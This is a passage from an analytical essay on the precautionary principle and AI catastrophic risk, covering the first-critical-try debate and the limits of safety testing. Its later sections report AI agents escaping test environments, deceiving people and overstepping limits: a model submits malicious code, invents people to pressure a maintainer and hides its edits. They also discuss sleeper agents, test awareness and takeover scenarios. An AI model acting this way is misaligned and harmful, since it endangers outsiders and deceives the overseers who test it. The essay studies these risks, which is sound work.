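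Wildavsky's alternative to anticipation was resilience, the ability to recover from harm that nobody expected. Money and attention spent on many imagined dangers, most of which will never occur, are not available when an unimagined one arrives. Van de Poel accepted this point and made resilience one of his conditions. Wildavsky still favoured anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it, but he thought such cases were uncommon.

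Genetic engineering gives some support to the case for trial and error. A permanent ban in 1975 would have blocked human insulin made by bacteria, which American regulators approved in 1982. But biologists developed the insulin despite the precautions that followed the Asilomar conference, so the example is stronger evidence against refusing all trials than against caution.

Wildavsky's objection to delay is strongest when the worst outcome has a limit. Suppose that a disease kills 10,000 people a year, and that a new treatment would end it but has a 1% chance of killing 500,000. The disease would kill 50,000 people during five years of further study, while the expected loss from using the treatment today is 5,000 lives. Wildavsky would be right to object to the delay. But if the 1% chance is of killing everybody, the expected loss is 80 million lives, so the delay looks justified.

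### When losses do not average out

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and three colleagues argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails altogether when ruin, their word for a terminal failure, is possible. Gains and losses average out over many attempts only for someone who survives each one.

Suppose a bet increases a gambler's wealth by half 99 times out of 100 and takes all of it the other time. The average return is 48.5% per bet, but a gambler who keeps staking everything has only a 37% chance of avoiding ruin over 100 bets, and about one chance in 23,000 over 1,000. The average stays high because the few who avoid ruin become enormously rich. A thousand separate gamblers could share their winnings with those who lost, but if humanity loses everything, no one else can make up the loss.

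Taleb and colleagues reserved their rule for harm that could spread through the whole system, and left local harm to ordinary risk management. They put most nuclear power in the local category and genetically modified crops in the global one. The second choice is hard to defend, because farmers have grown such crops on a large scale since the 1990s without anything resembling global ruin. The absence of a disaster so far doesn't prove that the crops were never dangerous, but it does show how much the rule depends on who decides which technologies count as ruinous.

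Wildavsky's side has a good answer too, since every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some chance of ruin. A society that gave up a risky line of research might lack the vaccine for a natural pandemic or the means to deflect an asteroid. If any chance of ruin were enough to forbid an action, every action would be forbidden, including a ban on the research.

This defeats the absolute version of the rule, but a comparison of the total chance of ruin on each path survives. Suppose that humanity faces a one in 10,000 chance of ruin every year. An experiment has a 1% chance of causing ruin immediately, and if it succeeds, it will halve the yearly risk. Fifty years of contained tests could first reduce the danger of the experiment to 0.1%:

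| Choice | Chance of ruin over 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| never run the experiment | 9.5% |
| run it now | 5.8% |
| run it after fifty years of contained tests | 5.2% |

With these numbers, waiting is the best choice and never running the experiment is the worst. Over only 100 years, however, running it at once is worse than never running it, because the lower yearly risk has too little time to make up for the initial danger. If people learned nothing from the fifty years of tests, waiting would be worse than running the experiment at once.

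Wildavsky's argument can justify an experiment that risks ruin only if the experiment lowers the risk of ruin from something else. More wealth or better medicines do not count unless they reduce that risk. Somebody also has to show that the experiment would lower the total risk of ruin, which is difficult when nobody knows the experiment's own risk to within a factor of a thousand.

### The case against AI developers

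The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made an early objection of this kind to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, which he presented in 2011. He argued that it was unethical to develop machines with general intelligence because they might improve themselves and outcompete people. He proposed boards of experts, like those that review medical research, to decide whether each project concerned a limited tool, such as a spelling checker, or might lead to a general intelligence. Projects of the second kind could lose their funding or be banned, except for work on safety. The boundary has since become harder to draw, because companies now sell general-purpose models that can correct spelling and do many other tasks.

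On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, took a version of the charge to court. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's law against unfair business practices (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on the day of the filing (Hetzscholdt, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, 2026). They also want to stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable AI.

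The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies know their systems could cause catastrophe and "have no realistic plan" to prevent harm. It begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their protected environments and broke into another company's platform. OpenAI took days to notice. Hetzscholdt adds that the agents were in internal security tests and that OpenAI acknowledged the incident. On Krohn and Weyer's account, OpenAI cannot claim the usual excuse for scientific error, because these trials did not stay in the laboratory.

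The plaintiffs also quote the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. That is 2.5 million times Price's rough limit. Amodei was talking about the whole future of AI, not one company's next model, but no plausible correction for that difference would close such a large gap. According to the complaint, Anthropic has also told investors that a catastrophic incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. If so, the threat of paying damages will not make anyone careful enough, which is a good reason to act before an incident.

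It is less clear that the law allows a court to do so. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call the companies' conduct a public nuisance and say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue to prevent such a disaster. By 13 November no court had ruled on the claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

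Hetzscholdt thinks the plaintiffs confuse incomplete understanding with a lack of control. Nobody can predict exactly how aircraft or medicines will behave either, and people use them because they can limit and monitor the risks. This is a fair criticism of the argument from ignorance. But people learned to control aircraft and medicines from failures that most of humanity survived, and the plaintiffs mainly fear a failure that most of humanity would not survive.

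Other plaintiffs have asked for less. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, though Claims Journal doesn't report how sure OpenAI would have to be.

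A freeze on five American developers would reduce the total danger only if others did not take their place. The Trump administration has cited competition with China as a reason to avoid large-scale regulation. An agreement among developers might help, but it carries a legal risk. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that an antitrust suit in September accused four of the same developers of coordinating to slow AI down, possibly harming their paying subscribers.

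## Does advanced AI have a first trial that cannot be repeated?

People can usually correct a faulty AI system by retraining it, restricting what it can do or switching it off. Developers have improved chatbots this way for years, much as engineers improved airliners. Some people who study AI argue that this method will fail the first time an AI system, or a group of them, could take irreversible control if it tried. They call that occasion the first critical try, and a failure on it would end humanity.

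### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known form of the argument in 2022. He applied it to alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims that people intend. Carlsmith (2024) quotes the central passage in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. Yudkowsky accepted that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems, but he argued that once they run a system powerful enough to kill everybody, they can't learn from a sufficiently bad mistake. He thought that with unlimited retries, they would find out within a hundred years what works.

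Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful and useful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thought that building AI with existing methods would almost certainly kill everyone. The huge number of trials that the rule of three requires therefore matters little to his argument, which depends only on the claim that success with safe systems will not carry over to dangerous ones.

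Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares built their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, around the same claim about superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at every kind of mental work. *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage that divides the development of AI into Before, when no AI could kill everyone, and After, when one could if it preferred to. Developers have to test Before, but the alignment has to hold After, so they can never "thoroughly test your alignment techniques in the real conditions that matter".

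Alignment that held Before might fail After because a more capable system has options that a weaker one lacked. Similarly, an untouched safe is not evidence that a cashier is honest if the cashier has never had the key. Yudkowsky also expected some problems to appear only in very capable systems. For example, an AI might work out that it should look more aligned than it is.

People might not be able to switch off an AI system that turned against them. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler gives the example of a superintelligence that escapes its developers' computers and spreads across the internet like a virus. Nobody could then unplug it, though that alone doesn't determine how much damage it could do.

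Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers usually can't repair after launch. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a later essay making the same case, describes NASA's Mars Observer. The probe cost $813 million and flew for 330 days before NASA lost contact with it, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had probably leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had adapted much of the probe from satellites that orbit the Earth and finish using their main engines soon after launch, so engineers could learn little about slow leaks from the satellites' good record.

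The lost probe shows how lessons can fail to carry over, but NASA was able to try again. It investigated the failure, built another probe, and put it into orbit around Mars in 1997.

### A sip of water

Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when he wrote his essay, takes the danger seriously but thinks that little follows from calling something a "first critical try". Someone who takes a sip from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because if the water contained a deadly poison, they could not learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is extremely unlikely.

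Every existential risk has a first try in this sense. Carlsmith imagines a small experiment near a supervolcano. All the evidence suggests the experiment could not set off an eruption. If the evidence is wrong, nobody would learn from the error, but that alone is no reason to cancel the experiment. Bethe took much the same view of the Trinity test. A critical try is worrying only if there is also reason to think failure is fairly likely.

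People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, and Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing. In May 1969, two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a landing craft to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back. Rehearsals like this let NASA learn enough at lower stakes to be reasonably confident about the real attempt. They were informative partly because the Moon's gravity is the same in a rehearsal as in a landing.

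According to Carlsmith, a core part of the worry about AI is that this kind of rehearsal will not work. He points out that this claim is separate from the claim that nobody can learn from a terminal failure, and needs its own evidence. Developers can still learn a great deal from failures that people survive, including from catching an AI that tries and fails to take over.

He also warns against assuming that survival must depend on skill. Developers might be unsure whether an AI is scheming, which means pretending to be aligned to gain power later. If the usual training methods don't produce schemers, careful and careless developers will both be safe, but the careless ones will still have taken an unacceptable risk because they went ahead without knowing this.

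### Four ways to lose control

Carlsmith places the first critical try at the point where AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. Until then, people are safe because AI can't take over. Afterwards they are safe only if it doesn't choose to. He describes four situations of this kind:

| Situation | What would end human control | How people might avoid the situation |
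|---|---|---|
| one AI | a single AI tries, without help from others | keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any one AI |
| coordinated AIs | several AIs agree to try together | rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stop them from coordinating |
| correlated action over a short period | many AIs seek power at about the same time, without any agreement | hardest to avoid, because cutting off communication is not enough |
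| correlated action over a long period | the same, but spread over a longer time | notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people could avoid the first situation and should try to. If power stays widely spread and defences keep improving, no single AI need ever be able to take over. This is a serious reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, but Carlsmith counts copies of a model as a single AI if they share an origin and work towards the same outcome, so a company running a million copies of its best model might have only one AI in this sense. It would also be hard to maintain a balance of power between the rest of the world and an AI that could quickly copy or improve itself.

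The usual way to keep one powerful AI in check is to use other AIs, which creates a new danger. People may need a second AI to defend their computers against the first, a third to supervise its work, and others to run their armed forces. None of these could take over alone, but together they might if they could coordinate. Carlsmith considers this outcome likely but not certain if AI development continues unabated. People could do some of the restraining themselves or use software that does not act on its own, and they could prevent the AIs from planning together in private.

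AIs that never communicate could still act at the same time. A war or a natural disaster might weaken human institutions and give many AIs the same reason to seize power. One AI's visible attempt might also prompt others to join in. If two AIs escape six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets going, but this is much less likely if they escape days apart.

The critical try may not have a clear beginning. Carlsmith notes that an attempt to take over would succeed with some probability, so developers might build a series of systems, each a little more likely to succeed at a takeover than the last. The developers would not necessarily know which system was the first critical try.

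One reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that people could lose control even if no AI were able to seize it, because they might start a process that they could not or would not stop, such as handing AI research over to machines. Another reader thought that only careful study of real systems could show what AI agents will do. Fifty years ago, this reader argued, an AI in every phone that everyone relied on for directions might have sounded like a system that could easily take over the world, but phone assistants turned out to be nothing like that. This argument is a good reason to doubt detailed stories about takeover, but it is less reassuring about an agent capable enough to deceive the people studying it.

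### Dangerous or uninformative

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, that a safety test of a sufficiently capable "long-term planning agent" is likely to be either dangerous or uninformative. Such an agent is a program designed to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a goal best over a long period.

Their main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act in ways that bring it more reward. If people might withhold the reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove them from the process. In an interview, Center for AI Policy's *Michael K. Cohen on Regulating*, Cohen said that a very advanced agent would probably be very good at maximising its reward, and that truly maximising it means eliminating anything that might interrupt it.

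Testers could give the agent a real opportunity to escape human control and see whether it tries. This would be a full-exposure trial, and the agent might escape. They could instead fake the opportunity by letting the agent believe that it is acting in the world while a sealed environment blocks the effects. The agent's behavior would then show what it would do with a real opportunity, unless it recognizes the test. In that case it has a strong incentive to behave well, because the testers will release it only if it passes.

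The value of a pass depends on how likely a dangerous agent is to recognise the test. Suppose that testers start with a 10% suspicion that an agent is dangerous. A safe agent always passes, and a dangerous one passes only if it recognises the test:

| Chance that a dangerous agent recognises the test | Chance that an agent is dangerous after passing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
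| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

Repeating the test may not help much. If a dangerous agent had a separate 50% chance of recognising each test, ten passes would reduce the probability that the tested agent is dangerous from 10% to about 1 in 9,000. But if half of all dangerous agents recognise every such test and the other half recognise none, ten passes would reduce it only to 5.3%. To rely on repeated tests, testers would have to know that the chances of recognition were independent, just as engineers would have to know that backup generators or separately written programs fail independently.

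Cohen thought that tricking agents would work for a while and then stop. Researchers might publish hundreds of papers showing that the technique worked on the best agents of the day, he said, but these would be irrelevant to agents that could recognise a test. This goes a little too far, because researchers could also learn from this work how quickly agents were getting better at recognising tests. The argument also applies only to tests that an agent passes. If an agent tries to escape from a sealed environment, people can learn that it is dangerous without anyone being harmed.

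Cohen, Kolt and colleagues concluded that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them. In the interview, Cohen suggested that regulators list the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, estimate how much computing power it would take to produce them, and ban long-term planning agents above that level. They could exempt systems that only imitate people, and relax the ban as scientists learned how to make the agents safe. He admitted that the ban would also catch some harmless systems.

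Some useful agents would fall outside the ban because they don't plan far ahead. Cohen had proposed one that works with a person in a sealed room and tries to maximize only the reward it receives before the door opens. By the time its advice could affect the outside world, it could gain no more reward. He conceded that businesses would find such an agent inconvenient.

*Position* (2025) describes the same difficulty with testing, but proposes regulating agents based on the sequences of actions they carry out on their own. Yoshua Bengio, who worked on the *Science* paper, returned to planning in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which argues that agents with long planning horizons are particularly dangerous because any plan to take control of humanity would probably be complex and take a long time.

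The exemption for systems that imitate people probably matters less than it did. In 2024 Cohen regarded chatbots as mostly imitators with some fairly weak reinforcement learning added. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that developers train their agents to get as much reward as possible.

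Cohen's account of why an agent would turn on people depends partly on the agent wanting rewards, but an agent trained on rewards may not want them. Christiano made this point in 2022 and added that an agent with almost any other goal might behave well in training to protect its future influence. If he is right, there is less reason to expect the motive that worried Cohen, but good behaviour in a test is even weaker evidence of safety.

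### Learning before the critical try

In his reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he argued that they can learn about alignment beforehand, for instance by building small models of alignment failures, or by trying to meet standards for understanding an AI's internal workings that they can't yet meet. He accused Yudkowsky of moving back and forth between the claim that the first critical try has to succeed and the claim that people can't learn about alignment before it.

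Yudkowsky had written that people could learn from weaker AI systems. In the discussion of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, one of his defenders complained that critics keep accusing him of denying this. He and his critics disagree instead about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still apply to stronger ones.

Christiano expected much of what developers learned from weaker AI systems to apply to stronger ones, because he thought AI would improve gradually. Developers would keep training their systems as they became more capable, so alignment would never have to hold across one very large jump in ability. He also doubted that an AI could hide its abilities for long, since training favours systems that do impressive things. He expected people to see AIs do slightly less impressive things before any AI could build a devastating new technology.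 Those earlier systems could also help with alignment research.

Training can reveal an AI's abilities without revealing its aims, though. A system could do its best on every task and still conceal what it would do with more power. Christiano answered that researchers can study such deception in advance. He wrote that people die if researchers fail to solve it, but that solving it lets them go on to study the other problems.

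Gradual progress also gives a warning only if some AI misbehaves before it is likely to succeed. Suppose that four successive systems would have a 1%, 10%, 50% and 90% chance of taking over if they tried. If the first one tries, it has a 99% chance of failing, and people can learn from the failure. If all of them are willing to take over but wait until the odds are good, the first attempt people see has a 90% chance of succeeding, even though the systems improved just as gradually. An AI might well try early if it is impatient, badly informed or afraid that its developers will soon replace it, but people can't count on that.

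Christiano had already conceded much of this in 2022. He thought a takeover might look like an abrupt coup, and that AI might go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it within years or even months. The makers of the Comet had to find its fault because an airliner that breaks up cannot carry passengers. Christiano thought AI developers, by contrast, could probably build profitable products without solving alignment, so their commercial failures would not force them to solve it in time. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions, but not much harder for science.

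### How fast is gradual?

Since then, Christiano has become much more worried. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026 and wrote that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) noted that he had long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe.

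In November Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The coin-flip estimate assumes that nobody slows down, so it is not directly comparable with his September figures. His one-year figure seems to have more than doubled in two months, but he had warned in September that it did not come from a precise or stable model.

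Christiano's main reason is that AI may soon take over AI research. AI systems that are better at research could then build still better ones, and he thinks algorithms could improve more in the six months after full automation than in the past decade. After a Comet airliner crashed off Elba in 1954, engineers needed about five months to see a Comet cabin split in a water tank test. At the pace Christiano describes, AI would advance as much during an investigation of that length as it previously did in several years.

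Such progress could still be gradual, with each system only slightly better than the last, but people would have less time to learn from each one. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* includes a similar prediction that steady improvement will end in a jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it. Christiano answered in 2022 that AI would speed up alignment research too, and he still hopes it will. But he told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, so people would be relying on AI systems to work out whether AI systems can be trusted.

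Christiano also seems to have moved closer to Cohen on testing. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can tell when they are being tested and are already adjusting their behaviour to suit the evaluator. Christiano wants developers to stop training larger models until they have reliable ways to slow down later. "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough," he said.

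Yudkowsky has been consistently pessimistic. In April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Carlsmith is more hopeful that the problem has a technical solution, and in September 2025 he presented his current picture of one in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*.

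### Where they disagree

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that a successful takeover would leave no second chance. Suppose two people also agree on an 80% chance that some AI, or group of AIs, will become able to take over, and on a 50% chance that ordinary training would leave it willing to do so. One thinks work on weaker systems has a 90% chance of finding and fixing the problem in time, and the other thinks 10%. The first should put the chance of a takeover at 4% and the second at 36%.

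They might also disagree about the other two numbers. Carlsmith thinks people can lower the first by keeping power spread out, but that this gets harder once people depend on AIs to restrain other AIs. Yudkowsky puts the second close to 100% for a superintelligence built with current methods. In 2022 Christiano thought nobody knew how hard alignment was, partly because so few people had worked on it. He also thought Yudkowsky was relying too heavily on his own failed attempts.

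The chance of fixing the problem in time depends on how long people have between a failure that reveals it and an AI that could take over, and on whether an AI behaves the same way when it has a real chance of doing so. People can gain time by slowing development, if enough developers agree. They can't observe an AI with a real chance of taking over without risking a takeover, but they can already find out whether weaker systems behave differently when they think nobody is testing them.

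## What do safety tests of current AI systems show?

Safety tests of AI models examine both what a model can do and what it tends to do. A capability evaluation might measure whether a model can break into a computer network when asked, while an alignment evaluation measures whether it does such things without being asked. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers alignment evaluation "a significantly harder scientific problem".

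Seeing a model behave well once doesn't prove that it tends to, whereas seeing it complete a task once can prove that it has the ability. Capability tests can also give wrong results. A model may fail only because the testers limited its computing power, or succeed only by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

Testers who conclude from a clean alignment test that a model will behave well in use are assuming that the test situations resemble the ones it will meet, and that it doesn't act differently because it is being tested. They are also assuming that nobody will later give it abilities or access it lacked in the test.

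### A rule that fits every test

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argued in *'Interpretability' and 'alignment' are fool's errands* (2024) that no amount of testing can justify concluding that a model is safe. A large language model can learn an enormous number of rules for turning inputs into outputs. However many tests it passes, its answers fit the rule "behave well" and also endless rules of the form "behave well until some condition holds, then do harm". The condition might be a certain date, or the model having real power. In Arvan's view, looking inside the model doesn't help, because researchers can examine its workings only under a finite number of conditions too. He concluded that the most anyone can hope for is to control models that may be misaligned, much as societies restrain people.

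The usual reply is that all reasoning from experience has this gap. Every emerald anyone has seen fits both the rule "emeralds are green" and the rule "emeralds are green until 2050 and blue afterwards". Nobody worries about the second rule, because nobody knows of anything that would make emeralds change colour. Arvan's argument applies equally to emeralds, bridges and aircraft, so it can't by itself show that AI is unusually hard to trust, which depends on how likely the harmful rules are.

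Suppose that, before any tests, developers think a model has a 90% chance of following a safe rule, a 9% chance of following a harmful rule that tests would expose, and a 1% chance of following a harmful rule that passes every test. If the model passes, the chance that it is safe rises to 90/91, or 98.9%. Another million tests of the same kind would not raise it further. The remaining 1.1% depends entirely on the developers' prior beliefs about harmful rules that pass every test, so they need other evidence about those rules, such as knowledge of how training shapes a model.

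In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to write secure computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with hidden weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not reliably remove the second habit. The experiment shows that a network can learn a rule of Arvan's kind and keep it through safety training. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a rule, because the researchers put this one there on purpose.

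Unlike in the emerald example, there is a known way that ordinary training might produce such a rule. If developers reward a model for behaving well whenever they are checking, it earns the same reward by following "behave well" or "behave well when someone is checking." The second rule is useful only to a model that can tell when someone is checking.

### Noticing the test

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this ability, called evaluation awareness, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both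 the models and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to reason about a written set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer, while unawareness made them more common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests, and nobody knows how much.

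### A test that reached strangers

In July 2026 AISI was running a routine test of hacking ability in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To measure the agents' full ability, AISI gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs across seven models.

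Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that in several cases the margin of safety had been narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

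Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The runs were not independent, so this fraction isn't a failure rate in the sense of the rule of three. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The conditions were also unusual, because the model ran without its filters and Anthropic doesn't sell it that way.

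Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so that mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI also admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

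The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI's staff learned of them on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and stopped every run within an hour. Like the staff at Chernobyl, the testers were running something more dangerous than they thought, although the worst realistic outcome here was damage to other people's software.

There have been other such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later noticed that the search had left out some tests with internet access, and found the fourth among those. A wider search of 481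 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. One of the four incidents dated from January, and the test's owners did not notice it for more than half a year.

### Replaying the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI replayed the attack in a simulation with no internet access. On a long task, an agent's software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary so that it fits in the agent's working memory. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

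With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in each of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

Models' answers to questions were a poor guide to their behaviour, although asking is much quicker than watching them work for hours. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often went on attacking in situations where, when asked, they said that this would harm real people. The gap between answers and behaviour depended partly on the wording of the question, and was clear in just three models when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

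Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was part of the exercise. It argued, for instance, that someone who openly used AI coding tools must be a character planted as a target, although many real programmers use them openly. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument that the models used, all supporting the conclusion that would let the task continue. They called this "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had rewarded whatever reasoning got tasks finished, but they lacked the information about the training to check.

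Mythos 5 mistook real people for part of a test and behaved badly. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues had feared the opposite failure, in which an agent recognises a test and behaves well to pass it. In either case, overseers can learn only a limited amount from the model's reasoning. Anthropic found that its monitoring would probably have missed one of the Mythos 5 incidents because the model's reasoning made the action look legitimate.

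### A hundred simulated challenges

AISI then built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which an agent could attack an outsider, and ran eight models on them:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for not doing so in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
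| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

OpenAI made the GPT models, and Anthropic made the others. The reasons come from the models' written reasoning, which may not be accurate.

GPT-5.5's clean record deserves less trust than the other one. The model mostly gave up because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so successors that can get past them might attack. OpenAI's next two models in the table did attack, at rates of 7% and then 32%. GPT-5.5 itself often continued the attack in the replay of the July incident. In that test, the summary showed an attack already under way, and the researchers counted preparations as well as deliveries. Since a model's record can change that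 much between two simulations by the same institute, neither should be expected to predict its behaviour in use very closely.

The best recent evidence for testing comes from Anthropic's models. Testers found a serious failure, learned a good deal about it in safe conditions, and saw it almost disappear in the models released after Mythos 5. Engineers learned about the Comet airliner's cabin in a similar way, but only after 56 people had died in two crashes.

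But those later models were also much better at recognising the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of its runs, and when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as one only 45% of the time. Both figures were far higher for the newer Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say with confidence whether the newer models were better aligned or just more aware of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra raises the same doubt about developers' alignment scores in general, writing that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the benchmarks.

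A model may also look worse than it is if it suspects that its surroundings are fake but not that anyone is checking its conduct. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in fewer than 10%. Astra might have attacked less often if it had believed that the victims were real.

Believing that a situation is simulated does not excuse the attacks, because models sometimes suspect a simulation when they are doing real work. OpenAI has found signs of this in 0.76% of its internal use, or 7,600 cases in every million. If a model will attack people it believes to be imaginary, its users' safety depends on it never mistaking them for imaginary people.

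### Sealing the laboratory

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet from a training environment that should have prevented it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Two months earlier, its agents had escaped from other tests and broken into another company's platform.

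OpenAI now trains its frontier models without any live internet connection. Its report *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building this "offline world" and setting the company's strongest models to look for ways out. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine whatever runs on them), new routes to the internet, and ways to pass messages between tasks that should have been isolated. The company could repair these weaknesses before a less cooperative model used them. The method assumes that the models report everything they find, and whether they do is a question of alignment.

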